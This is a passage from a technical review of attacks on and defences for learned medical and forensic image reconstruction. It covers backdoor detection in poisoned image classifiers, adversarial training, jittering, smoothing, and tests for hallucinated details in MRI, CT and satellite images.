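|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, 1% | 0.986 | 99.6% | 1.000 |
| X-rays, 5% | 0.940 | 99.8% | 0.999 |
| X-rays, 10% | 0.894 | 99.5% | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 0.934 | 91.6% | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 0.811 | 96.0% | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 0.545 | 0.0% | 0.545 |

Both methods failed on CIFAR-10 at 10% poisoning, although the backdoor worked 97% of the time. Each CIFAR-10 class contains a tenth of the images, so moving another tenth into one class with false labels makes that class half poisoned. The clustering method flags a group only if it makes up at most 35% of its class, so it flagged nothing. The X-ray class was only 28% poisoned at the same overall rate.

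Tamang leaves the spectral failure unexplained, but the way the score is calculated may explain it. If the clean and poisoned pictures form two tight groups, the class average lies closer to the larger group, so the smaller group gets higher scores. At 1% poisoning, the poisoned pictures make up one eleventh of their CIFAR-10 class, so they would lie ten times as far from the average as the clean ones and score 100 times as high. At 5%, they make up a third of the class and would score four times as high. At 10%, the groups are equal in size and would have equal scores. Poisoning more data would therefore make an attacker harder to catch with this method, at least up to that point.

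Clustering also raised false alarms. In two of five runs on clean CIFAR-10 data, it flagged 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 pictures. It flagged no X-rays in the unpoisoned runs.

The good X-ray results are limited to a classifier, a fixed visible trigger and images of only 28 × 28 pixels. Tamang did not test triggers designed to evade detection, such as FIBA's. Both methods sort pictures by class label, which restoration data do not have, so a developer would need another way to group the pairs before looking for outliers. Both also require the training data, which a hospital or police force that buys a finished program will rarely have. Such a buyer has to rely on behavioural tests and evidence of where the software came from.

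## Training and designing more stable methods

A developer can make a method less sensitive to altered measurements by changing its training or the way it computes an image. Most of these changes make the images somewhat less sharp or accurate, or increase computing time. They reduce the harm that a perturbation of a given size can do but don't eliminate it, and they don't protect against a supplier who has put a backdoor in the model.

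### Giving up some realism

Ohayon and colleagues advise practitioners to guard against manipulation by accepting a worse joint perceptual index W, which means images that look less real or match their measurements less closely. A developer can do this by leaving out the GAN loss and training only for low pixel error. RRDB was trained this way, and its faces hardly changed under the attack that added make-up to GFPGAN's faces. A developer can also keep the GAN loss and penalise output changes caused by small shifts in the measurements, as in the earlier toy problem. The images become blurrier, but their squared error need not increase.

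The theorem behind this advice gives a minimum Lipschitz constant for realistic methods but no maximum for unrealistic ones, so a method that produces blurry images can still be unstable. None of the CT networks that Gandikota and colleagues attacked was a generative model, yet one lost 26 dB under a 1% perturbation. Giving up realism makes stability possible, but the developer still has to train or design for it.

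### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the network while training it. Raj, Bresler and Li (2020), in *Improving Robustness of Deep-Learning-Based Image Reconstruction*, adapted this idea from image classifiers. For each training image x, the loss is

‖f(Ax) − x‖² + λ‖f(Ax + δ) − x‖²

The attacker chooses the perturbation δ, no larger than ε, that maximises this loss. Training then adjusts the network f to minimise the average of these worst-case losses. The first term keeps the network accurate on normal measurements, and the second penalises its error under attack.

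Finding a new δ for every image at every update is slow, so Raj and colleagues trained a second network to produce δ from the measurements in a single pass. This network learns to increase the error while f learns to reduce it. In the first rounds, f is close to random and attacking it is meaningless, so the researchers started training with the first term alone.

They also argue that the perturbation should be added directly to the measurements. The 2019 tests by Antun and colleagues searched for a change r to the image and perturbed the measurements by Ar, which can miss the worst attacks. Suppose a device records one pixel at full strength and another at 1% of its strength, and the method multiplies the second reading by 100 to compensate. Changing the second pixel by 0.1 changes its reading by 0.001 and the output by 0.1, which looks harmless. But changing the reading directly by 0.1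 changes the output by 10.

For linear methods, and with one δ shared by all images, Raj and colleagues worked out exactly what adversarial training does. It leaves strongly recorded parts of the image alone and limits the amplification of weakly recorded ones. If a part is recorded at strength r, λ is 1 and only this part needs limiting, the multiplier falls from 1/r to

r / (r² + ε²/2)

With r = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the multiplier falls from 100 to about 2, so the attack on the second reading moves the output by 0.2 instead of 10. But a real detail of brightness 1 in the second pixel comes out at 0.02, so the method has become stable by removing almost all of that pixel's signal.

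The researchers tested deep networks on handwritten digits, with about one measurement for every 8 unknowns, and on celebrity faces of 64 × 64 pixels, with about one for every 12. They used a gradient search to find perturbations to attack each trained network. The adversarially trained networks had lower error at every perturbation size than networks with ordinary training, a penalty on large weights, or a constraint on the Lipschitz constant. With a well-conditioned measurement matrix, which recorded all the measured patterns at similar strength, they were more accurate even without an attack. With a less well-conditioned matrix, the networks were about equally accurate on unperturbed data, and the advantage of adversarial training grew with the size of the perturbation. The tests included no medical scans.

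Deep networks have no guarantee of stability. Adversarial training prepares a network for the perturbations that its search finds, but a stronger search or a different kind of change may still succeed.

### Training against missed details

A network can also leave a small lesion out of the reconstructed image when nobody has tampered with the measurements. In 2020, Cheng and colleagues proposed training MRI networks to avoid this failure, and *Adversarial Robust Training of Deep Learning MRI Reconstruction Models* extends the method to real knee injuries.

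The search adds a feature of ten connected pixels to the complete scan, deletes k-space lines as usual, and checks whether the feature survives reconstruction. It tries 11 random shapes and positions per image and keeps the one the network reconstructs worst. During training, the error in and around the feature is weighted ten times as heavily as the ordinary loss. In more than 99% of cases the feature left a trace in the remaining k-space data, so most failures came from the network rather than from a complete loss of information.

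The researchers trained a U-Net and I-RIM, an iterative network, on single-coil knee scans. In the table, "lost" is the share of images for which the search found a feature that the network failed to reconstruct. The last column gives the change in average error inside boxes that a radiologist drew around real abnormalities.

| Network and acceleration | Lost, before / after | PSNR, before / after (dB) | Error on real abnormalities |
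|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net, fourfold | 88.9% / 3.4% | 31.85 / 31.78 | +1.2% |
| U-Net, eightfold | 93.0% / 13.4% | 29.85 / 29.84 | −1.4% |
| I-RIM, fourfold | 10.6% / 0.01% | 32.45 / 32.48 | −1.7% |
| I-RIM, eightfold | 91.0% / 2.9% | 30.95 / 30.98 | +0.3% |

The training nearly eliminated the failures it was designed for, with almost no loss in PSNR, but it barely changed how well the networks reconstructed real injuries. Training directly on the radiologist's boxes worked better for I-RIM, reducing its error on abnormalities by about 9% at both accelerations, while the U-Net's error rose by about 4% at fourfold acceleration and fell by about 4% at eightfold. After this second kind of training, the networks were about as likely as before, or more likely, to lose the artificial features, which suggests that those features don't closely resemble real injuries.

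This training makes a network respond more strongly to faint features, whereas defending against altered measurements usually requires making it respond less strongly. An attacker who adds the faint trace of a lesion to k-space might therefore fool such a network more easily. Developers would have to test for this separately.

### Adding noise during training

Jittering means adding random noise to the measurements during training while keeping the clean image as the target. The noise hides tiny differences between measurements, so the network can no longer rely on them. For small amounts of noise, jittering has about the same effect as penalizing how steeply the output changes with the input.

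Suppose each true pixel value x has variance 1 and the measurement is x plus noise of variance 0.25. A linear denoiser multiplies the measurement by a factor a, and its mean squared error is

(1 − a)² + 0.25a²

The best factor is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, with an error of 0.20. If the developer adds training noise of variance 0.75, the total noise variance becomes 1 and the trained factor is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. A perturbation of 0.4 then moves the output by 0.20 instead of 0.32. On ordinary measurements, which lack the extra noise, the error rises to 0.25 + 0.0625 = 0.3125.

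Krainovic, Soltanolkotabi and Heckel (2023) proved in *Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering* that, for this kind of denoising, jittering with the right amount of noise gives the best possible linear defence against a worst-case perturbation of limited total size. Their formula gives the right factor for each perturbation size. The next table applies it to the example, assuming an image with many pixels. Perturbation size is the perturbation's sum of squares divided by the signal's.

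| Size of perturbation | Best factor | Ordinary error | Worst-case error | Worst-case error with a factor of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1% | 0.76 | 0.202 | 0.276 | 0.278 |
| 45% | 0.50 | 0.3125 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

The factor of 0.5 is therefore correct only for a very large perturbation. Even then the defence helps little, since a program that always returned zero would have an error of 1. Against a small perturbation, the ordinary denoiser is almost as good as the best linear denoiser.

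Jittering helps more when the measurements are incomplete or heavily blurred, because ordinary training then produces less stable networks. Krainovic and colleagues trained U-Nets to denoise photographs, to deblur them, and to reconstruct single-coil knee MRI at fourfold acceleration, then ran a gradient-based attack on each network. Jittering matched adversarial training for denoising. For deblurring and MRI, it clearly improved on ordinary training, but adversarial training did better. Random noise is spread equally across all directions, while a worst-case perturbation is concentrated in the directions that the method amplifies most.

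Jittering also made images smoother, particularly when the researchers used a lot of noise. Its advantage over adversarial training is speed. Training a single denoiser on a graphics processor took 3.0 hours with jittering, the same as ordinary training, and 9.7 hours with adversarial training that used three attack steps per update. The researchers trained networks at a range of noise levels to find the right amount of noise, which adds to the total training time unless that amount can be calculated from theory.

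Earlier evidence on jittering is mixed. Genzel and colleagues found that it prevented a breakdown in their network, but Krainovic and colleagues cite a deblurring network that remained sensitive after training at constant noise levels. The unstable CT networks had also trained on noisy data. Developers can't assume that noise in the training data is enough, and must match its level to the attack.

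### Smoothing the output

Randomized smoothing adds noise when the method is in use. The program makes many noisy copies of the input, runs the method on each, and averages the results:

g(y) = average of f(y + η), with η random noise of standard deviation σ

For classifiers, this gives a guarantee. The program reports the label with the most votes among the noisy copies, and the size of the majority determines how large a perturbation must be to change that label.

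This guarantee doesn't carry over directly to image restoration, which averages the outputs for the noisy copies instead of choosing the most common one. Suppose a method returns +1 for positive measurements and −1 for negative ones, and σ is 0.1. At a measurement of 0.05, about 69% of the noisy copies give +1, so the average is 0.38. A perturbation that lowers the measurement to 0.01 reduces the average to 0.08, and the restored pixel loses most of its brightness. A classifier would still report "positive", as it would for any perturbation smaller than 0.05. Even before the attack, the smoothed value was 0.38, whereas the method by itself would have returned 1. Smoothing replaces the sudden jump between −1 and +1 with a gradual change, and the intermediate values look like blur.

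Krainovic and colleagues also point out that smoothing has no effect on a linear method, because the noise averages out. If a method's output is bounded, smoothing does limit how fast the output can change with the input. For a pixel with brightness between 0 and 1, the limit is about 0.4/σ.

Liang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Robust MRI Reconstruction by Smoothed Unrolling (SMUG)*, found that smoothing a whole MRI network in this way was ineffective. They instead smoothed one part of MoDL, an unrolled network that alternates between a denoiser and a data-consistency step. In each of its eight rounds, SMUG makes several noisy copies of the current image, denoises each one, and passes their average to the data-consistency step. Plain averaging can blur fine structure, so a second version learns how much weight to give each copy.

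Liang and colleagues prove that SMUG's output cannot change by more than a fixed multiple of the perturbation, provided the denoiser's output has a limited size. At realistic settings the multiple is too large to be useful. In every round, it can grow by a factor of about

M / (√(2π) σ)

where M is twice the largest possible norm of the denoiser's output. For a 320 × 320 image with a typical pixel value of 0.2, that norm is 64, so M is at least 128. With σ = 0.01, the noise level that the researchers used when smoothing the whole network, the factor exceeds 5,000, and after eight rounds the bound exceeds 10²⁹. To keep the factor below 1, σ would have to be more than 50 times the full brightness range, and no image would survive that.

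The experimental results are more encouraging. The researchers attacked each method separately on fastMRI brain and knee scans, changing k-space values by up to 2% of the largest value. Under attack, SMUG had higher PSNR than MoDL and the network with whole-pipeline smoothing, and it was about as accurate as MoDL on normal data. On knee scans, the weighted version beat both adversarial training and Score-MRI, a diffusion model, by more than 1 dB. Adversarial training also lost more accuracy on normal data and helped less against random noise. SMUG took about 25 seconds per scan, compared with nearly five minutes for Score-MRI.

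A perturbation limited to 2% of the largest value could still easily exceed the true signal at high frequencies, because the signal is far stronger at the centre of k-space than at the edges. The test therefore covers more than invisible changes. However, the search took only ten steps, and twenty-step searches on CT networks had stopped well short of the worst case, so SMUG may be less stable than these results suggest.

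### Limiting how fast the network can change

Developers can also design the network to limit how much it amplifies changes in its input. A layer with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 never amplifies a change, and neither does a network that only applies such layers in sequence. Without this constraint, amplification can multiply from layer to layer. Ten layers with a constant of 1.5 each could together amplify a change by a factor of up to about 58.

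Raj and colleagues tested a constrained network, called a Parseval network, which is trained with a penalty that encourages this property. It produced significant artefacts under larger perturbations and did worse than adversarial training. This result is weak evidence against strict constraints, because a penalty pushes the network towards the limit without enforcing it.

Heckel and colleagues describe a more specialised approach, monotone operator learning (MOL). It applies a single network block repeatedly until the image stops changing, and keeps the block's local Lipschitz constant low. They report that this gives theoretical guarantees and robustness without sacrificing performance.

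A monotone correction leads to a guarantee in a few lines. Suppose the final image x̂ balances the data against a learned correction F, so that

Aᵀ(Ax̂ − y) + F(x̂) = 0

F is strongly monotone if, for any two images x and x′, the inner product of F(x) − F(x′) with x − x′ is at least m‖x − x′‖², for some m above zero. Let an attacker change y by δ, and let d be the resulting change in x̂. Subtracting the two balance equations and taking the inner product with d gives

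‖Ad‖² + m‖d‖² ≤ ‖Ad‖ ‖δ‖

The right-hand side is at most ‖Ad‖² + ‖δ‖²/4, so ‖d‖ is at most ‖δ‖/(2√m). With m = 0.01, the output can change by at most five times the size of the perturbation, for any attack. If the constraint holds only near the training images, the guarantee also holds only there.

The limit also applies to differences that the method should show. In the earlier two-pixel example, the images (5, 5) and (9, 1.01) have sums of 10 and 10.01. A method with a Lipschitz constant of 5 can return images at most 0.05 apart for these sums, although the true images are 5.65 apart. It must therefore be wrong by at least 2.8 on one of them. Gottschling and colleagues proved that even a very stable method can insert false details, so a low Lipschitz constant does not guarantee a correct image.

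### Correcting the image against the data

ACID, a system that Wu and colleagues designed for CT and MRI, repeatedly corrects a network's image by applying a sparsity step and comparing the image with the measured data. In each cycle, the network reconstructs an image from the remaining difference, and ACID adds that image to the current one.

The argument that this process converges assumes that the network's error is always smaller than the image it is trying to reconstruct. If the error is at most 30% of that image, at most 30% of the visible part remains uncorrected after the first pass, 9% after the second and 2.7% after the third. Errors in the null space leave no trace in the data, so the cycle can't detect them. Wu and colleagues expect a well-trained network to keep them small.

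Wu and colleagues assume that the network meets this condition to explain why ACID converges. The condition must also hold for the difference images, which may look nothing like the anatomy the network trained on, and an attacker would try to find cases where it fails.

They tested ACID with two of the networks that had failed in 2019, using CT scans with 50 angles and MRI scans with 10% of k-space. Small text that DAGAN had made almost unreadable was clear in ACID's images, which also had higher PSNR and SSIM than those from a classical sparsity-based method. ACID removed the distortions that perturbations caused in the original networks. There is weaker evidence that ACID withstands an attack on the complete cycle, as discussed in the section on CT.

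ACID requires more computation because every correction runs the network and the sparsity step again. It also relies on the measurements being correct. If an attacker has added the trace of a tumour to the sinogram, making the image fit the data more closely will tend to preserve the tumour.

### Sampling several possible images

The theorem does not apply to a stochastic method, because the variety in its outputs can come from fresh random numbers. In the earlier example, where the true value is +1 or −1 with equal chance, a coin toss gives perfectly realistic and consistent answers. It is also stable, because changing the measurement does not change the odds.

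The probabilities of the possible images are stable, but individual samples vary. If 30% of the images that fit a scan contain a lesion, a single sample will show no lesion 70% of the time. A doctor who sees only that sample can't tell how likely a lesion is. With ten independent samples, the chance that none shows the lesion falls to about 3%. Software that fixes the random numbers so that it produces the same image every time hides this uncertainty.

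An attacker can also try to shift the probabilities of different outputs. *Outlier-robust Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Bayesian Inverse Problems* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on how far measurement errors can shift them in DPS, a widely used diffusion method, when the forward model is linear. The change in the output distribution is at most a constant times the squared size of the error. This bound covers both chance errors and deliberate ones, but the theorem does not give the size of the constant for a real scanner.

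The bound also grows without limit as the error grows, so a few wildly wrong readings could ruin the image. Yang and colleagues fix this by giving less weight to readings that the current image cannot explain. If r is the difference between a reading and its predicted value, its weight is

w(r) = 1 / √(1 + r²/c²)

With c = 1, a difference of 0.1 keeps 99.5% of its weight and a difference of 100 keeps 1%. The product of difference and weight never exceeds c, which limits the influence of any single reading. The researchers proved that the total change in the distribution therefore stays below a fixed limit, however extreme the measurements. In their tests, the weighting improved results on contaminated data and stayed competitive on clean data. However, a low c also reduces the influence of good readings.

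Outlier noise consists of a few large errors, perhaps from a faulty detector, while the attacks on CT changed every reading by 1% or less of the range. If c is a tenth of the range, a difference of 1% keeps 99.5% of its weight, so this defence would have almost no effect on such an attack. It would be more useful against an attacker who changed a few readings a lot. It could also reduce the weight given to a real but unusual feature, because a feature the model did not expect can produce large differences.

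*Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) addresses false details that come from the model itself. It divides each diffusion step into two parts. First the model moves the image towards something realistic, and then a correction moves it towards the measurements. Unsupported details can enter in the first part, and the correction may fail to remove them. The method tests the first move by stepping a short distance in the opposite direction and running the model again. It then applies the new move to the original image and leaves the measurement correction unchanged.

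On 1,000 faces, the new method improved PSNR over DPS for both deblurring and filling in a missing square. Among filled-in faces with a clear majority choice, people chose the new method in 91.9% of cases without seeing the originals and in 91.1% when they could see them. For blurred everyday pictures, most comparisons were ties. The missing square covered a quarter of the image, and the measurements could not determine exactly what belonged there, so a face that people judge more faithful may still have the wrong eyes. Jin and colleagues measured faithfulness on ordinary degraded images, so their results are weak evidence of how the method would handle measurements that someone has altered on purpose.

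### Attacks designed with the defence in view

A defence can seem to work because the attack was made for a different method, or because the defence confuses the attacker's search. An adaptive attack avoids these problems because the attacker knows how the defence works and includes it in the calculation when searching for a perturbation that changes the final image.

Results for classifiers are a reason for caution about defences that include noise during training. Zantedeschi and colleagues proposed one such defence, but when Carlini and Wagner retested it in 2017, they found only small gains compared with adversarial training, according to Krainovic and colleagues.

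Jittering and adversarial training change only the network's parameters. The finished network has no extra component to bypass, so an ordinary white-box attack on it is adaptive. Defences that add noise or repeated corrections are harder to test. With SMUG, for example, a gradient computed from one set of noisy copies may point in the wrong direction for the next, so a thorough attacker would average gradients over many sets.

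| Defence | Attack on the defended method | Difficulty for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Training for pixel error (RRDB) | 100 gradient steps through the restorer and a classifier | None |
| Adversarial training | Gradient search on each trained network | None |
| Training against missed details | New random search for features that the network loses | None, but the search tried only 11 features per image |
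| Jittering | Gradient search on each trained network | None |
| SMUG | 10 gradient steps on each method | Random noise in every round |
| ACID | Gradient search through the whole cycle | Many repeated steps |
| Robust diffusion sampling | Outliers or ordinary degradation instead of an attack | Random noise and many steps |

Even an adaptive search can stop too early. One check is to test the defended method on perturbations made for other methods. If any of these does more damage than the perturbation made for the defended method, the search has missed the worst case. More steps and several random starting points also help the search find stronger perturbations.

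The gradient attacks used to test adversarial training, jittering and SMUG all maximised the error over the whole image. A defence could do well in these tests and still fail against an attack that targets one ligament or nodule, like the localised attacks on knee MRI and lung CT.

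## Checking a finished reconstruction for false details

A radiologist or forensic examiner who doubts a detail in a computed image has no true image to compare it with. They may have the measurements, a description of the device, and other pictures of the same patient or scene. Tests based on this material can rule out some false details, but most assume nobody has altered the measurements.

### Checking against the measurements

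The most basic test is data consistency, which compares the actual measurements with those the finished image would produce. A gap larger than noise can explain means that the image, the forward model or the data contains an error. Iagaru and colleagues prove that if a method's output always matches the measurements to within a noise limit ε, any false detail it transfers can change the measurements by at most 2ε. The test therefore catches a large false tumour that the scanner would have recorded clearly.

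The test does not catch a detail in the null space, such as the difference between (5, 5) and (9, 1) in the two-pixel example. It also fails if someone has altered the measurements. When the attacker in that example raises the reading to 10.01, the false image matches the altered reading, so the gap is zero.

A test that adds up the differences between the measured readings and those predicted from the image can miss a false detail, even one that changes the predictions. Suppose there are 10,000 readings, each with noise of standard deviation 1. For a correct image, the squared differences add up to about 10,000, give or take 140. If a false detail changes the predicted readings by amounts whose squares sum to 100, it raises the total by only about 100, which is within the normal variation. An examiner who already suspects that detail can do better by checking whether the differences follow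 the pattern it would produce, because that signal would be ten times the noise.

The test also depends on a correct forward model. Shangguan and Goyal (2026), in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling with Uncertain Forward Models*, point out that errors in an assumed blur or detector response carry over into the reconstruction. In their motion-deblurring tests, several diffusion methods assumed an average blur. Allowing for uncertainty about the blur cut the squared error by 51% to 92%. This matters for surveillance photographs because the examiner rarely knows the real blur.

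### Comparing learned and classical reconstructions

A defender could also reconstruct the same data with a classical method and look for a suspicious difference. Buğday and colleagues tried this with the attack that inserted a white line into MRI scans. In their scenario, the defender receives only k-space data and has to decide which scans someone has altered. They expected that total variation, the classical method, would not produce false details, so a difference between its image and the network's might reveal an attack.

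One test reconstructed normal and attacked scans both with total variation and with a network, then compared the two reconstructions of each scan by PSNR, normalised error and SSIM. The values for normal and attacked scans overlapped almost entirely for both the U-Net and VarNet. The one exception was an unusual peak in SSIM near 10%, which appeared only in the U-Net's brain scans. No threshold could reliably separate the two groups, even though the attack had not been designed to evade this test.

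One likely reason is that the two methods already differ on normal scans. If they match at 30 dB, adding a 60-pixel line at half the brightness range lowers the match only to about 29.4 dB, and differences between patients could easily hide so small a drop. But the attacks often distorted much more than the line, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Total variation may also have reproduced some of the false structure, as it did in Genzel and colleagues' test with added ellipses. Comparing the images region by region might work better than using a single score for the whole image, but this experiment did not test that.

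Buğday and colleagues chose not to train a neural network to detect attacked scans because an attacker can add the detector's output to the loss and search for a perturbation that fools both the reconstruction network and the detector. Earlier detectors for other kinds of adversarial input failed in this way, and the researchers thought another trained detector would create a false sense of security. They call instead for detectors with a mathematical guarantee against worst-case perturbations.

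### Searching for other images that fit

Iagaru and colleagues ask a more basic question: could a different realistic image have produced the same data? Their first method needs a collection of realistic images, the forward model and a noise limit ε. For a new measurement y, it works as follows:

1. Compute the measurements that each image in the collection would produce without noise.
2. Keep the images whose computed measurements lie within ε of y.
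3. Measure the distance between every pair of images that remain. The largest distance is the estimated diameter of the feasible set.
4. Show the two most distant images to an expert, who judges whether the difference matters.

The worst error of any reconstruction is at least half the estimated diameter, as it is for the true diameter, so the data cannot show whether details smaller than this are real. If a reconstruction is realistic and consistent with the data, its false details can be no larger than the true diameter.

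The estimate may be too small to serve as that upper limit. Suppose the collection contains (5, 5), (9, 1) and (2, 3), the reading is 10, and ε is 0.5. The first two images fit the reading and are 5.66 apart. If the collection lacked (9, 1), only (5, 5) would fit and the estimated diameter would be zero, although the reading would be just as ambiguous.

With enough images, the estimate approaches the true diameter from below. The proof assumes the images are independent random samples and every kind of realistic image has some chance of being included. If the collection has no images of a rare disease, a scan can look less ambiguous than it is. If no image fits the data, the method gives no answer.

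The automatic search was useless for the MRI scans that Iagaru and colleagues tested. They searched more than 16,500 brain slices for pairs that could have produced the same eightfold-accelerated data, but even the closest pairs differed by more than noise, since the U-Net's reconstructions still showed the details that distinguished them.

Their second method tests one detail at a time and needs no match for the whole scan. The user first checks that the reconstruction looks realistic and fits the data. They then take a replacement for the doubtful region from another image and keep only the part of the change that lies in the null space. In MRI, this part consists of the spatial frequencies that the scanner skipped. The user adds it to the reconstruction and blends the edges. For example, a radiologist could try to cover a suspected lesion with healthy tissue. If the result looks natural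 and the lesion is gone, the measurements cannot show whether the lesion exists. If the lesion remains, or the result looks unnatural, the data support the lesion.

This test requires a known, linear forward model and an expert who can judge realism. It also misses ambiguity caused by noise, so a nodule could pass the test even if the low-dose CT scan is too noisy to establish that it is real.

To compare the theory with actual errors, Iagaru and colleagues made 2,000 pairs of brain images by replacing the central ventricle, a fluid-filled space, with one from another scan. They kept 1,686 pairs after removing those whose measurements or reconstructions differed too much, or whose reconstruction did not fit the data. The U-Net's larger error on each pair was usually more than half the distance between the images, but of the same order of magnitude. Some errors exceeded the full distance,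 so the estimated diameter was not a safe upper limit.

The automatic search worked better on satellite images. The task was to enlarge Sentinel-2 images fourfold, so that each pixel covered 2.5 metres of ground instead of 10. With only 179 pairs of images, whole-image matches were unlikely, so the researchers cut them into more than 160,000 small patches. Many patches had several possible high-resolution versions. Because the search ignores the surrounding patches, it allowed one patch in a forest scene to be farmland, which is unlikely but physically possible. A diffusion model's errors were often close to half the estimated diameter, which suggests that it returned an image near the middle of the possibilities instead of a sharp guess.

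In manual tests on the same kind of image, testers could replace buildings in good condition with buildings in poor condition without changing the low-resolution picture, so no method could determine which version was true. An attempt to remove a group of houses only blurred them, which means the data supported their presence.

The automatic search can require a lot of computation. Comparing 160,000 patches with one another takes about 25.6 billion comparisons, and the distances between the images that fit must then be computed. The researchers had supercomputer time and report no running times. Checking a single new measurement takes only one comparison per image in the collection, so assembling a representative collection may be the harder task for a hospital. The manual test requires an expert's time for each doubtful detail.

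Iagaru and colleagues did not test either method against an attacker. If the noise and the perturbation together stay below ε, the true image still belongs to the feasible set, so a good enough collection could include it as an alternative. A larger perturbation can exclude the true image from the set. If an attacker has added a lesion's full trace to the recorded frequencies, null-space changes will fail to cover the lesion, and it will wrongly pass the test.

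### Repeated samples and uncertainty maps

If a stochastic method is run several times on the same measurements, details that appear in only some of the images are doubtful. How often a detail appears indicates how likely it is to be real only if the method has the right forward model and noise level, uses a prior (its learned assumptions about which images are likely) that suits the patient, and generates images in proportion to their probability given the measurements.

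Current diffusion methods often fail at this last step. *A Statistical Benchmark for Diffusion Posterior Sampling Algorithms* (2025) tested three algorithms on four problems, using artificial signals for which the correct distribution is known. None produced correctly calibrated samples. *PosteriorBench* (2026) found that a method can match the observations while misrepresenting the uncertainty or missing a distinct possibility. Its problems come from physics, such as fluid flow, but missing a possibility in a medical scan could hide an alternative diagnosis.

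*Beyond Accuracy* (Qiu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score that can be computed without the true image. It measures how well the samples match the distribution implied by the forward model and the learned prior. The score can expose a faulty sampling algorithm, but a method with a wrong prior could still score perfectly.

A wrong prior can make the samples agree when they should not. Suppose 10% of a hospital's patients have a certain lesion, and a scan's data are ten times as likely with the lesion as without it. The correct probability of a lesion is then about 53%. If the model learned from a population in which only 0.1% had the lesion, its estimate would be about 1%. Ten samples would have a 90% chance of all looking healthy, and the user would then see almost no uncertainty about whether the lesion is there.

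Altered data have a similar effect. If an attacker has added the trace of a lesion to the measurements, a well-calibrated method may show the lesion in nearly every sample.

Deterministic networks can also produce uncertainty maps, which mark the pixels most likely to be wrong. In *Interval Neural Networks as Instability Detectors for Image Reconstructions*, Macdonald, März and colleagues (2020) tested whether three kinds of map respond to adversarial perturbations. An interval network gives a lower and upper limit for each pixel. A variance network predicts the likely size of its own error. Dropout runs a network many times with random parts switched off and measures how much the results vary.

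The attacks altered a random 50 × 50 pixel patch of the output in two tasks, denoising photographs and repairing CT scans that were missing 30° of angles. The table shows the correlation between the change in each map and the change in the image, where 1 is perfect.

| Uncertainty map | Denoising | Limited-angle CT |
|---|---|---|
| Interval network | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Variance network | 0.81 | 0.48 |
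| Dropout | 0.20 | 0.28 |

The first two maps clearly responded to the attacks. In a second test, the researchers modified CT scans by inserting the outline of a dove, which was absent from the training data. The interval network again did best, with a correlation of 0.52.

These results are of limited use to a radiologist. The correlations compare the map for an attacked image with the map for the same image before the attack, which a hospital may not have. The attacks also weren't designed to keep the map unchanged. An attacker who knew about the map could add that goal to the loss, as they could with a trained detector. The networks learned their limits and variances from training images, so they can understate the uncertainty for anatomy those images did not include.

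### Maps and scores that need a true image

Several other measures of false detail require the true image, so they are useful for testing a method but not for checking a particular patient's image. Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, divide each image into a part that the measurements determine reliably and a null-space part that they do not. They can check the first part without the true image by comparing it with a simple linear reconstruction. For the second, they subtract the true image's null-space part from the reconstruction's to get a map of errors that come from the prior.

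Their MRI test shows how a change in patient population affects these errors. They trained a U-Net on 2,500 adult brain images and simulated single-coil scans with threefold acceleration. On 69 adult test images, the U-Net made visibly smaller null-space errors than total variation. On 69 images of children who had undergone epilepsy surgery, taken on different scanners, it lost this advantage and produced false structures. Without the true images, a user could still display what the U-Net had added in the null space, but could not tell which additions were wrong.

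Null-space maps also have practical limits. Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, note that developers may lack the exact forward model of a commercial scanner, that the matrix calculation can require too much memory, and that no general rule determines which errors in the map count as false details. The maps also miss errors in tasks such as denoising, where there may be no null space.

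Tivnan, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination Index*, address this last problem by comparing distributions instead. They repeatedly simulate noisy measurements of a known image, reconstruct each one, and compare the results with the true image plus ordinary noise of a matching level. The index is the Hellinger distance between the two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. For two bell curves with the same standard deviation s and centres a distance Δ apart, it equals

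√(1 − exp(−Δ²/8s²))

In tests on microscope images of brain tissue, with 64 noisy versions of each image, more denoising steps lowered the squared error but raised the index. The smoother images therefore contained more invented structure.

The index has several weaknesses. It assumes normally distributed errors, and it is always 1 for a method whose output is supposed to be noiseless. It can also be too sensitive to harmless differences that cover a large area. If every pixel of a 256 × 256 image is off by 5% of s, the index is almost 1, so a false lesion can hardly raise it. For a 16 × 16 patch with the same offset, the index is about 0.28. *On hallucinations in AI-generated content for nuclear medicine imaging (the DREAM report)* (2025) recommends computing it on small patches.

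Tivnan and colleagues suggest that the index could serve as a warning label for radiologists. Since nobody has the true image of a new patient, the label would have to come from earlier test cases. It would be too reassuring if the new patient had a disease missing from those cases.

Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, proved a limit on how certain a realistic method can be. They measure uncertainty by the entropy power of the error, which equals the variance when the error follows a bell curve. A method is perfectly realistic if its outputs match the distribution of true images behind each measurement, and such a method has at least twice the uncertainty that the measurements leave open. The earlier toy problem, in which posterior sampling had twice the smallest possible error, is an example. In tests on enlarging and filling in photographs, no tested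 method combined high realism with low uncertainty.

Entropy measures spread, so it doesn't detect errors that are always the same. In theory, a deterministic method with a wrong prior could give everyone glasses and still have the minimum uncertainty for each photograph. Entropy is also very hard to estimate for whole images, so Cohen and colleagues had to use an upper bound in their experiments, and calculating that bound requires true images.

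Kc and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration compare small patches of a reconstructed image with the same patches from a complete scan, one band of spatial frequencies at a time. Their method flags a patch if the two stop matching at too low a frequency. In one CT image, a GAN had turned a single loop of bowel into two, an error that was hard to notice without the complete scan for comparison.

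*HalluGen* (2025) found that whole-image scores, including PSNR, SSIM and a learned similarity score, rated some images with false details above correct but slightly blurred ones. Expert labels are also unreliable. When two experts marked false regions in 50 images, their agreement was 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Independent evidence

New measurements can settle a question that the original ones left open. The next table compares four sources of further evidence.

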